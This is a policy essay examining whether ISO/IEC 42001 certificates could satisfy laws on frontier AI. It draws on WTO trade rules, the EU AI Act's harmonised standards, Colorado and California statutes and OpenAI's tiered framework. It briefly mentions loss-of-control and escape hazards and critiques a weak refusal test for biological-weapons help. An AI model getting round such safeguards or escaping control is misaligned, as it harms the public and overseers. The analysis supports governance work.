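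The exporting country would also have to prove that the standard is an effective and appropriate way to achieve the law's aim. This is probably the weakest part of its case, because 42001 certificates are issued to organisations, not to individual models. A developer could release one model that refuses to discuss pathogens and another that coaches a novice through growing them, and a customer couldn't tell from the certificate which was which. Good management might make the second release less likely, but the exporting country would need evidence that it does so reliably enough to replace a test.

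The outcome depends a lot on how the panel defines the rule's aim. In the palm oil case, the EU described its objectives broadly, as fighting climate change, preserving biodiversity and respecting public morals. Malaysia said the real objective was protectionism. The panel did not have to accept either description, and concluded that the aim was to limit the risk of emissions from indirect land-use change.

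A broad aim such as "trustworthy AI" would help the exporting country, because a management standard can plausibly contribute to it. It is much harder to argue that the same standard stops models from helping people make biological weapons. The importing country should therefore state the narrow aim in the law and in its notification to the WTO. The EU's notification of the AI Act listed consumer protection, health and safety, quality requirements and harmonisation, according to Azevedo. Those aims might be accurate for such a wide-ranging law, but they would be a poor model for a law directed at weapons.

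### Is the test stricter than necessary?

Even if the ISO argument fails, the law must still satisfy the necessity test in Article 2.2. An alternative the exporting country proposes counts only if it is reasonably available, restricts trade less and contributes as much to the law's aim.

Malaysia lost on this article too. It had argued that nobody can observe or measure indirect land-use change. When the panel assessed the science under Malaysia's discrimination claim, it reasoned that accepting this objection would deprive governments of the right to regulate risks that are hard to measure or that scientists have not studied enough. It asked whether the evidence gave the EU a reasonable basis for distinguishing between crops, and found that it did. This reasoning should help a government that regulates biological misuse of AI, because nobody can calculate the probability that a given model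 will lead to an attack. The government would still need evidence that models can give meaningful help with an attack and that its test detects this ability.

A 42001 certificate would be a weak alternative, for the reasons already given, but the exporting country could propose better ones. For instance, the importing country could accept test results from a qualified laboratory in the developer's own country. Article 6 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to do this whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. The importing country could also allow a capable model onto the market if the developer has safeguards that reliably block dangerous answers. If it refused both options without a good reason, its law would start to look more restrictive than necessary.

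### How the EU lost anyway

The EU's win on ISO standards was only part of the result. The WTO panel's conclusions include a long list of breaches, mostly in how the EU had put its rule into practice:

- The EU had not reviewed its data on crop expansion in time. The Commission's 2019 decision used figures for 2008 to 2016.
- A supplier could get a batch of palm fuel exempted by having it certified as low-risk, but the criteria were deficient. Some were vague, and a ten-year limit put palm at a disadvantage because the trees take several years to bear fruit.
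- The EU had not notified other members of the draft rule or the certification procedure, and had not organised a process for comments.

The first two of these made the EU's administration of the rule discriminatory under the TBT Agreement and undermined the EU's defence under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods. The panel accepted that the phase-out was necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, but found that the EU had administered it arbitrarily. The panel also ruled against a French tax measure that denied palm fuel a benefit available to rapeseed and soybean fuel.

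One of the three panellists went further in a separate opinion, finding something arbitrary about singling out palm oil when other crops, notably soybeans, appeared to pose the same kind of risk. The panellist concluded that the phase-out did not have an exclusively legitimate objective. If one more panellist had agreed, the EU would also have lost on the substance of its rule.

An AI law could easily run into the EU's problem with old data, and sooner, because developers release new models every few months. If a regulator kept using the test it had when the law passed, that test might no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones two years later.

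A law on the largest models could also be challenged as discriminatory, because most countries have no frontier developer and would be restricting only imports. That alone does not make the law discriminatory. But if the size threshold sat just above the country's best domestic model, and smaller models could give the same help with weapons, a panel would want to know why the threshold was set there.

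Vague criteria are the hardest problem to avoid. A developer needs to know what its model has to do to pass, but a regulator cannot safely publish detailed questions about making pathogens. Article 10.8 of the TBT Agreement helps a little, because it lets governments withhold information if they consider disclosing it contrary to their essential security interests. The regulator could keep the questions secret and publish the testing procedure, the pass mark and how to appeal.

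### Goods or services?

All this applies only if an AI model counts as a good, because the TBT Agreement does not cover services. A model built into a robot or a phone is part of a good. But most people use frontier models over the internet, on computers the developer controls, which looks much more like a service. A downloaded model is somewhere in between, and WTO members have never settled how to classify digital downloads.

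Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, finds the AI Act difficult to evaluate under existing WTO agreements because they were not made for this technology. Go (2026), an official in South Korea's trade ministry, is more specific in *Legal Challenges Posed by the EU AI Act to the WTO TBT Agreement*, pointing out that the TBT Agreement presupposes tangible goods that stay the same, whereas AI has features of both goods and services and changes over time. Unlike a crash test of one car, which provides information about the rest of the production run, a test of a hosted model can be out of date the next day if the developer alters the model.

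Online services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its rules on market access and equal treatment with domestic suppliers apply only in the sectors each country has listed in a schedule of commitments. Many countries based their schedules on a provisional United Nations classification from 1991, which has no entry for AI. A chatbot might count as data processing, a sector in which at least 77 countries have made commitments, while a diagnostic model might count as a health service, which a country may have left out of its schedule. The exporting country would have to find a commitment that covers the model before it could complain that its developer had been shut out.

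ISO standards also have less force under GATS. Under Article VI:5, panels must take account of international standards when they judge certain licensing requirements and technical standards for services, but only standards that the regulating country itself applies. GATS does not require countries to base their regulation on international standards, and it has no equivalent of the TBT presumption. So if the model is a service, the exporting country's argument about ISO/IEC 42001 mostly fails.

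A regulator shouldn't rely on this too heavily, because the same law will often cover a model in several forms. According to Azevedo, the EU told the TBT Committee that its draft AI Act applied to AI systems whether or not they were embedded in physical products. Governments have also become less inclined to argue that a measure falls outside the Agreement. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, studied 47 concerns about digital products that members had raised in the committee. Governments sometimes made this argument in earlier cases, as South Korea did for a wireless internet standard and China did for rules on where companies store data. Lachmann found no recent examples, and the EU did not make the argument for the AI Act. This is evidence of how governments behave rather than a legal ruling, and a government with a weak case could still raise the point before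 a panel.

### National security

The importing country might argue that biological weapons are a security matter outside the WTO's authority. GATT and GATS both have a security exception, which lets a member take certain kinds of action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. These include action relating to nuclear materials or the supply of military establishments, and action taken during war or another emergency in international relations. A panel decided in Russia–Traffic in Transit (2019) that it could check whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each country judges this for itself.

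A peacetime law to guard against misuse by private individuals does not fit these circumstances well. A separate clause protects actions a country takes under its United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. This may fit better, because Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring biological weapons. However, the resolution does not mention AI models, and a panel would have to accept that banning the sale of untested models is a way of carrying it out.

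The TBT Agreement has no article of this kind, and it is unclear whether a government can use GATT's exception to excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement. The TBT preamble does recognise that countries may protect their essential security interests. India once argued in the TBT Committee that its telecommunications rules were outside the Agreement because they served national security. The United States replied that the Agreement lists national security as an objective of the regulations it covers, as Lachmann recounts. The US reply seems right. National security is a legitimate reason for a strict rule under the TBT Agreement, but a government would still have to show that the rule is no more restrictive than necessary.

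Security arguments may work better in practice than the law suggests. Lachmann thinks national security has informally become a "quasi-exception" in the committee, because governments are less willing to discuss measures they regard as vital to it.

### A dispute with no working court of appeal

Malaysia began its case in January 2021 and got a ruling in 2024. A dispute over an AI law could take as long, and the law could stay in force throughout. By the time of a ruling, the developer would probably have released several successors to the model it had wanted to sell.

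The losing side could then appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to decide appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. Such an appeal, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void", leaves the panel's report without legal effect. In October 2026 the WTO's General Council again failed to agree on reforms, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

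As a partial substitute, the EU, China, Japan and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. China could therefore pursue a complaint against an EU law on frontier AI to a binding result. If the United States brought the same complaint, the EU could block the outcome by appealing. That would be embarrassing, because the EU has passed legislation that lets it retaliate against countries that do this to it, but WTO law doesn't prevent it.

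Formal disputes about technical regulations were uncommon even when the Appellate Body worked. Lachmann counts 57 disputes that involved the TBT Agreement, of which 11 led to findings under it. By late 2025, members had raised 886 trade concerns in the TBT Committee and submitted over 61,000 notifications. The WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026) reports that the committee discussed 79 concerns in four days at its hundredth meeting in November 2026. A government that drafts a strict AI law is far more likely to face questions in the committee than a dispute panel.

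### What governments have asked about AI laws

A trade concern is a formal question or complaint that one member puts to another in the committee, often while the measure is still a draft. A member can raise one without a legal finding, and other members can join in. Azevedo estimates that by June 2025 governments had notified more than 500 measures on digital products, including AI, drones, connected devices and medical software, and that about 50 of these had led to trade concerns. These figures are rough because the search relied on keywords and sorting by hand.

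The AI Act is the best-documented example. The EU notified its draft in November 2021, and China raised a concern in March 2022 with eight points. It came back in November 2022 and at meetings in 2023. Azevedo describes the main exchanges:

| China's concern | The EU's reply |
|---|---|
| The definition of an AI system is too broad | It is meant to be technology-neutral and builds on the OECD's definition |
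| Authorities should not have access to source code | They need it to assess high-risk systems, and must give reasons for a request |
| Conformity assessment procedures | Providers follow the procedures in the relevant legislation |
| The penalties may be disproportionate | They follow the model of other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation |

The EU gave China explanations but made few changes. China eventually stopped asking for a narrower definition, though the one in the final Act was still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU was willing to clarify its law for others but not to take much input from them. Research on another major EU law likewise found that trade concerns led at most to secondary and technical amendments. Azevedo also found the discussions of AI measures rather superficial, with little attention to technical solutions. However, governments settle many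 matters bilaterally, and the public minutes do not show how.

Other large members have been just as stubborn. Governments raised one concern about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025, and China showed no sign of being willing to change the law. The EU and China can hold out because foreign companies will accept a lot to sell in their markets.

A smaller country would have less room to refuse, particularly if frontier developers could decline to offer their models there. It would also face experienced opponents. The United States has raised 25 of the 47 digital concerns in Lachmann's study, China 21 and the EU 18, sometimes jointly, while smaller developing countries have hardly taken part. If such a country proposed a biological weapons test, other governments in Geneva might well ask early on why an ISO certificate was not enough, and its officials would need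 an answer before they notified the draft.

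## Which laws already lean on these standards, and why did the EU decide they were not enough?

A standard can become a benchmark without the WTO. Legislators can write it into a statute, regulators can accept it as proof of compliance, and companies can cite it in documents the law requires them to publish. The legal benefit to a company of following the standard ranges from a strong presumption in its favor to none.

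The EU's AI Act relies on standards for most of its technical detail, so EU officials had to examine the ISO and IEC texts closely. They initially preferred international standards, but concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the law and asked for a European standard instead.

### How the AI Act uses standards

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, roughly those that act as a safety component in a regulated product or help make decisions in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Providers must manage these systems' risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be or which tests a provider must run. It leaves those details mainly to CEN and CENELEC, which are made up of the national standards bodies of 34 countries and are the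 European counterparts of ISO and IEC.

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the product does not conform. A company can comply without following the standard, but then it has to show that it complies.

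Unlike the TBT presumption, which protects governments, this one protects companies. It applies only if the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO standard that the Commission has not cited could therefore help a government defend its law at the WTO without giving companies this protection under EU law.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021.

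ISO and IEC standards started with an advantage because the Commission prefers to use international standards where it can, and the Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO lets CEN adopt an ISO text in full as a European standard. JTC 21 followed the same policy. Its internal dashboard, reprinted in the ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), shows it adopting ISO and IEC documents on terminology, machine learning and the data life cycle largely unchanged. According to a note on the dashboard, this minimises divergence and speeds up delivery.

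### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

JTC 21 made an exception for the most important subjects. By September 2024 it had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, "due to the specificities of the European context". The dashboard's entry for ISO/IEC 42001 read "Will not be harmonised by the EC."

The fullest published explanation comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from 2024, sets out what a standard must do to support the Act, and existing international work falls short in several ways:

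- It tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.
- It often looks at the organisation, whereas the Act regulates products and services.
- Some of it is only guidance, which cannot give anyone a presumption of conformity.
- It does not address many modern systems, including those built on generative AI.

The brief describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", though it adds that some clauses are relevant and that a new standard could refer to them. Its disclaimer says these are the authors' own views. But the Commission takes the same position on 42001 in its FAQ, and gives the mismatch as its reason for requesting a new standard on quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to make sure its systems comply with the Act.

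The JRC brief does not name ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on AI risk management, although people often cite the JRC as having rejected both standards. The brief concludes that published ISO/IEC work takes "a very different approach" to risk objectives and definitions, and 23894 is the most obvious candidate for that description. Even if its definition of risk matched the Act's, 23894 would still be inadequate because it contains only guidance.

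CEN and CENELEC had nonetheless published 23894 as a European standard by the time of the 2024 newsletter. They later seem to have done the same with 42001, since the British Standards Institution (BSI) now calls it BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, and EN marks a European standard. A company can therefore follow a European standard and still get no presumption of conformity under the Act, which a buyer could easily miss.

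### Whose risk?

The JRC's main objection is about what "risk" means, and it is largely right. ISO's general risk management vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and those objectives are set by whoever is managing the risk.

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and the system wrongly turns down one applicant in fifty. The bank risks lost business, a fine or bad publicity, and it might reasonably decide that these cost less than fixing the system, even though an applicant could lose a house. A bank that manages its own risks very well may do little about the risks to applicants.

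The objection has limits, though, because an organisation can make other people's safety one of its objectives, and ISO's definition then covers harm to them. ISO and IEC also published ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, in 2025, after the JRC wrote its brief. The JRC claimed only that ISO's work tends to focus elsewhere, not that ISO ignores the public. Still, ISO's definition lets an organisation choose whether to count harm to outsiders, while the AI Act requires it to.

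This matters more for catastrophic risk than for loans. A company can lose only what it owns, but a biological attack could cost society far more than any AI developer is worth, and most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. A developer that considered only the risk to itself would leave out nearly all of the harm.

### What CEN and CENELEC are writing instead

The European replacement on risk management is prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the official preview of the May 2026 draft, appears to address the JRC's objection. The document covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect people.

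The drafters still borrowed heavily from ISO's work on product safety. They took their definition of risk management from a guide that ISO and IEC wrote for medical device standards, and their definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the standard on managing the risks of medical devices. They put ISO 31000, the general standard on organisational risk, in an annex that contains no requirements. So the EU was still willing to draw on international standards, but it preferred ISO's product safety tradition to the management tradition that SC 42 had followed for AI.

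The draft's scope includes "health and safety", which is broad enough to cover mass death. It requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a note confirms that misuse can be intentional. However, the process starts from the system's intended purpose, which is awkward for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything.

Unlike 23894, the European draft contains requirements, including that a provider must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two providers could follow it properly and reach different decisions about the same system. Management standards share this weakness, although the draft at least constrains how the provider sets its criteria.

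The draft covers evidence in separate clauses on test plans, real-world testing and test reports. It also expects providers to follow the state of the art, which it defines as current, generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. That definition is sensible for a hiring tool but would be a problem when testing for biological weapons risk, where the best methods may be only a few months old.

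The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) previews the October 2025 draft, in which quality can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. This ties the management system to an external target, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation mostly works towards its own objectives.

The status of each main standard, given below, comes from the Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, and from later notices.

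| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; German comment period closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18229, three parts | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
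| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

The German dates come from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry by Germany's national standards body.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2025, the two bodies announced that they could publish a draft without a formal vote if it passed the enquiry stage. The committee would then address any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary.

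CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) hailed the first result: "This standard changes everything." But EN 18286 gave no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The EU thus got its first harmonised standard for AI almost three and a half years after requesting standards in ten areas.

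It is also not entirely clear how much that standard protects a company. A recital in the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A strict authority might therefore argue that a company that follows EN 18286 still has to prove it complies with Article 17, though the company would be well placed to do so.

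The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. The rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's second recital, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

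ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. If the Commission had accepted it for quality management, providers would have had a standard on that subject nearly three years sooner. The other nine areas would still have needed standards, so the postponement might have happened anyway.

### The gap for frontier models

None of this work is directly about frontier models. The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which has applied since August 2025 and includes the rules on systemic risk. The Commission left those obligations out of its standardisation request. A harmonised standard could also give developers of these models a presumption of conformity, but the Commission had not asked for one as of October 2026, as European Parliament Research notes.

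The Commission instead points developers to its Code of Practice, which is voluntary and does not carry the presumption. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but in the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this duty concerns high-risk systems and the product laws they overlap with.

EU officials compared ISO/IEC 42001 with rules on things like hiring software and medical devices, so it would be wrong to cite the EU as having found that the standard fails to cover catastrophic risk. Their reasons for deciding it was not enough also apply to frontier models, however, because there too a certificate would cover the organisation and not the model.

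The European standards may not fill the gap either. They could apply when a developer builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, and the JRC wanted them to cover such cases. But they mostly wouldn't apply to a company that offers the model as a general chatbot.

### Colorado: part of a defence

Colorado gave ISO/IEC 42001 a more direct role than the EU did. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. As first passed, the Act also gave companies an affirmative defence, which let them avoid liability if they proved certain facts.

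To use the defence, the company had to discover and cure the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with a recognised risk management framework. The Act named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and allowed equivalents at least as strict.

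So a 42001 certificate would have helped a company that had found and fixed its own mistake, but it would not have given the company immunity. That seems a reasonable use of a management standard, since management systems are meant to find and fix mistakes. Legislators postponed the Act in 2025, before any company could use the defence, so it produced no evidence about whether the incentive worked.

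The defence also covered only discrimination. A company can cure a discriminatory loan decision by reconsidering the application, but it has no similar remedy after helping someone release a pathogen. Legislators who copied Colorado's defence for frontier AI would therefore need to tie it to what the company did before releasing its model.

### California: disclosure without a reward

California's SB 53 is more relevant because it concerns catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to have a safety framework that covers their use of national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001 or any other standard, and a developer that follows one gets no presumption of compliance or legal defence.

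This fits the law's general approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes that approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the means to check. It also reports that New York and Illinois have already followed California with similar frameworks.

The disclosure rule can still have some effect, because SB 53 makes developers comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer that promised in its framework to keep a 42001 certificate would make a voluntary standard legally binding on itself, though it could avoid this by using vaguer wording.

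Outside SB 53, a developer sued for negligence could also offer its compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that it took reasonable care. American courts generally treat such evidence as relevant but not conclusive, and the plaintiff could reply that the standard did not address the hazard that caused the harm.

### What OpenAI does with ISO/IEC 42001

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how a company can cite standards under these laws. It serves as both the company's SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU Code of Practice. According to its introduction, OpenAI's approach to frontier risk "is informed by" emerging standards, including ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. OpenAI also credits a proposal for policies that link safeguards to a model's capabilities, made by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

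The parts of the framework that deal with catastrophic risk draw more on METR's idea than on ISO's. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of several hazards. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI uses similar tiers for cyberattacks and loss of control. It commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

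OpenAI set these tiers itself. A developer's management system could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 with quite different tiers, or with none. The standard may well have influenced how OpenAI assigns responsibilities and reviews its procedures, but "informed by" does not commit OpenAI to any particular clause.

OpenAI is more definite about information security. It lists by number four ISO standards that it says its security programme aligns with, and says the programme is supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, a common kind of outside audit. Companies have used ISO 27001, the best known of the four, for two decades, and customers often ask for it. The AI standards may eventually become as useful, but OpenAI's framework shows only that a frontier developer finds ISO 42001 worth mentioning.

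### The case for relying on ISO anyway

A company that sells AI in forty countries would much prefer to run one management system than a separate one for each country. If each government invented its own terms for risk, testing and oversight, the company would spend money translating between them, and a small company might not enter some markets at all. Common terms also let regulators compare what companies tell them with what the same companies tell regulators abroad.

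The EU has kept some of these benefits. JTC 21 uses ISO's vocabulary for AI. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex showing how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* suggests that companies with a 42001 system can use a mapping between that system and the Act's obligations. BSI sells both standards, so it has an interest in presenting them as complementary. The JRC, which has no such commercial interest, also thought the Europeans could reuse parts of 42001, and it saw ISO's work on transparency as a possible "solid foundation".

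The case against relying on a standard is strongest where following it gives a company the most legal benefit. If the EU had harmonised 42001, which covers how a company manages itself, a provider could have followed it and shifted the burden of proof on public safety to the authorities. In California, following 42001 gives the provider no legal benefit, so the standard's gaps do less damage. A government that wants to use ISO standards cheaply and safely could accept them for terminology, record-keeping and assigning responsibilities, and write its own rules on which risks are acceptable and how developers must test for them.

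Relying on any standards body also hands part of the law to a private committee, which is an argument against European standards as well as ISO's. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the European AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is more pressing because CEN and CENELEC can now skip the formal vote, so a standard can carry legal weight before the committee has dealt with the objections to it.

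The EU's decision may help other governments that want to depart from ISO's texts. Under the TBT Agreement's code of good practice, standards bodies should build on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, for example because of "an insufficient level of protection". The JRC's brief is a technical argument of that kind about 42001, written by a public body. But a government that copied EN 18286 would have to defend it on its merits. On the reasoning in US–Tuna II, it would not get the TBT presumption, because CEN and CENELEC are not open to standards bodies from every WTO member.

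## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate prove?

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it manages its AI work in an orderly way. It has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, and has a procedure for correcting mistakes. The certificate doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has tested its models or agreed that their risks are acceptable.

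India adopted the standard unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the full text. ISO's official preview, which ends with clause 4, has the same wording up to that point.

### The seven clauses

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Context (clause 4). The company works out which issues affect its management of AI, whose expectations matter and which of them it will address. It then decides what the management system covers and writes this down.
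- Leadership (clause 5). Top management adopts an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities.
- Planning (clause 6). The company sets its risk criteria, assesses risks, decides how to treat them and assesses the impact of its systems on people. It also sets objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable".
- Support (clause 7). Staff must be competent, and the company must control its documents.
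- Operation (clause 8). The company carries out its plans and checks whether its risk treatments work. It repeats its assessments at planned intervals, or when it proposes significant changes.
- Performance evaluation (clause 9). The company decides what to measure and how, audits itself, and reports to top management for review.
- Improvement (clause 10). If the company breaches a requirement, it has to deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check that its remedy worked.

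A company already certified to ISO 27001, the information security standard, will recognise nearly all of this, because ISO uses the same clause numbers and much of the same text in all its management system standards.

Clause 6 matters most for catastrophic risk. The developer first identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", which is the inward-looking approach that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre objected to. But it must then assess how those risks could affect individuals and societies as well as itself. This is stricter than ISO's general definition of risk, which would let a developer leave the public out. The developer still writes the risk criteria, so it decides how much harm to the public is acceptable, and its own managers approve any remaining risk.

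### The impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover the consequences of the system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse". The company must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, but it can choose which outsiders see them.

The phrase "foreseeable misuse" is the strongest basis in the standard for addressing the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Several frontier developers have published policies on this kind of misuse, so they could hardly tell an auditor that they had not foreseen it.

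But the standard gives developers little help in finding such hazards. The guidance in Annex B lists possible effects on society, including greenhouse gas emissions, employment, misinformation, national security and access to healthcare. Its examples of misuse concern loans, elections and deepfakes, and it mentions deaths from malfunctions in systems such as self-driving cars. Neither the clauses nor the annexes mention biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control. Clause 4 does require every organisation to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, a requirement ISO now puts in all its management standards. The standard could have named a catastrophic hazard in the same way, even though it is meant for companies of every kind.

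According to ISO's public abstract, ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how and when to carry out the impact assessment during a system's life, and how to document it. A conscientious developer could use it to turn one sentence about misuse into a proper procedure. But 42001 does not refer to this guidance, so an auditor cannot refuse a certificate because the developer ignored it.

### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

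Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for keeping risks in check. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition groups them as follows:

| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools and computing used |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on society |
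| System life cycle | 9 | Define tests and criteria for using them |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep to the system's intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with other companies |

A company does not have to use all the controls in Annex A. It decides which controls its risks call for, checks them against the annex in case it has missed any, and produces a statement of applicability that lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify leaving out a control on the grounds that its own risk assessment did not find it necessary.

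Excluding some controls would achieve little. A developer that excluded all four controls on impact assessment would still have to do an impact assessment, because clause 6 requires one. An auditor would also be unlikely to believe a frontier developer that said it didn't need testing.

The company can also add its own controls, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens. Once the filter is in the statement of applicability, the company has to run it and monitor whether it works, and the auditor can check both. A developer with a strict frontier safety framework can therefore make much of it auditable.

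Annex B gives guidance on every control, some of it good. Its guidance on reporting concerns recommends anonymity, staff with real powers to investigate, and protection from reprisals. These measures would be valuable at a frontier developer, where an employee may be the first to learn that somebody skipped a test. However, a company does not have to follow the guidance, or explain in its statement of applicability why it hasn't.

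The control on testing requires a company to "define and document verification and validation measures" and to specify criteria for using them. The guidance suggests evaluating the system for risks to people and society, and setting acceptable error rates and release criteria, but it contains no pass mark. If a system fails the company's own criteria, the guidance recommends reconsidering its intended use, its performance requirements and how the company deals with the effects on people. A company could follow this advice by withdrawing the model or by relaxing the requirement.

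### A frontier developer applies for a certificate

Suppose a frontier developer wants a certificate for a line of models. Its research division trains the models, and its product division hosts them and sells them to businesses. The company limits the management system to the product division. The standard allows this because, when an organisation is part of a larger entity, "organization" means only the part within the system's scope. The audit would then exclude the training runs and any models that only the researchers use. The product division would still have to control what it receives from the researchers, much as it would with an outside supplier.

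The product division next decides that a model is unacceptable if it gives a novice substantially more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does. Staff test this by asking the model 200 dangerous questions, and it passes if it refuses 95% of them. A biosecurity specialist would probably be appalled, because the model could answer ten questions and still pass, those ten might be the most dangerous, and nobody has tried to trick it into answering the rest.

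A knowledgeable auditor could object that this test is not valid. Clause 6 requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and clause 9 requires measurement methods that ensure valid results. But the standard doesn't define validity for a test of this kind, so it would be the auditor's opinion against that of the company's own experts.

| Subject | What the developer decides | What an auditor can fail it on |
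|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which divisions, models and uses to include | Having no documented scope, or neglecting activities within it |
| Risk criteria | How much risk is acceptable | Having no criteria, or assessing risks without using them |
| Misuse | How likely and how serious each misuse is | Leaving foreseeable misuse out of the impact assessment |
| Tests | Methods, thresholds and testers | Not doing the tests it documented, or using methods that cannot give valid results |
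| Release | What a model must achieve first | Releasing a model that has not achieved it |
| Remaining risk | Whether to accept it | Having no approval from the designated managers |

The items in the right-hand column have some value, because a developer in a commercial race will be tempted to skip its own procedures, and an auditor who samples the release records may notice. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer follows its own rules, so a company with a lax framework can get the same certificate as one with a strict framework.

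On scope, someone following ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has to consider harm to society and foreseeable misuse, but could still overlook particular catastrophic hazards. On obligation, the standard contains many requirements that a developer could fail to meet, but none of them limits how dangerous a model can be.

ISO/IEC 42001 is weakest on evidence. The developer has to keep records, but it doesn't have to bring in outside testers, try hard to draw out dangerous capabilities, or publish what it finds. It must make its AI policy and the controls it needs available to interested parties, but only "as appropriate". California's SB 53 at least makes large developers publish their frameworks, so critics can see if the thresholds are too loose.

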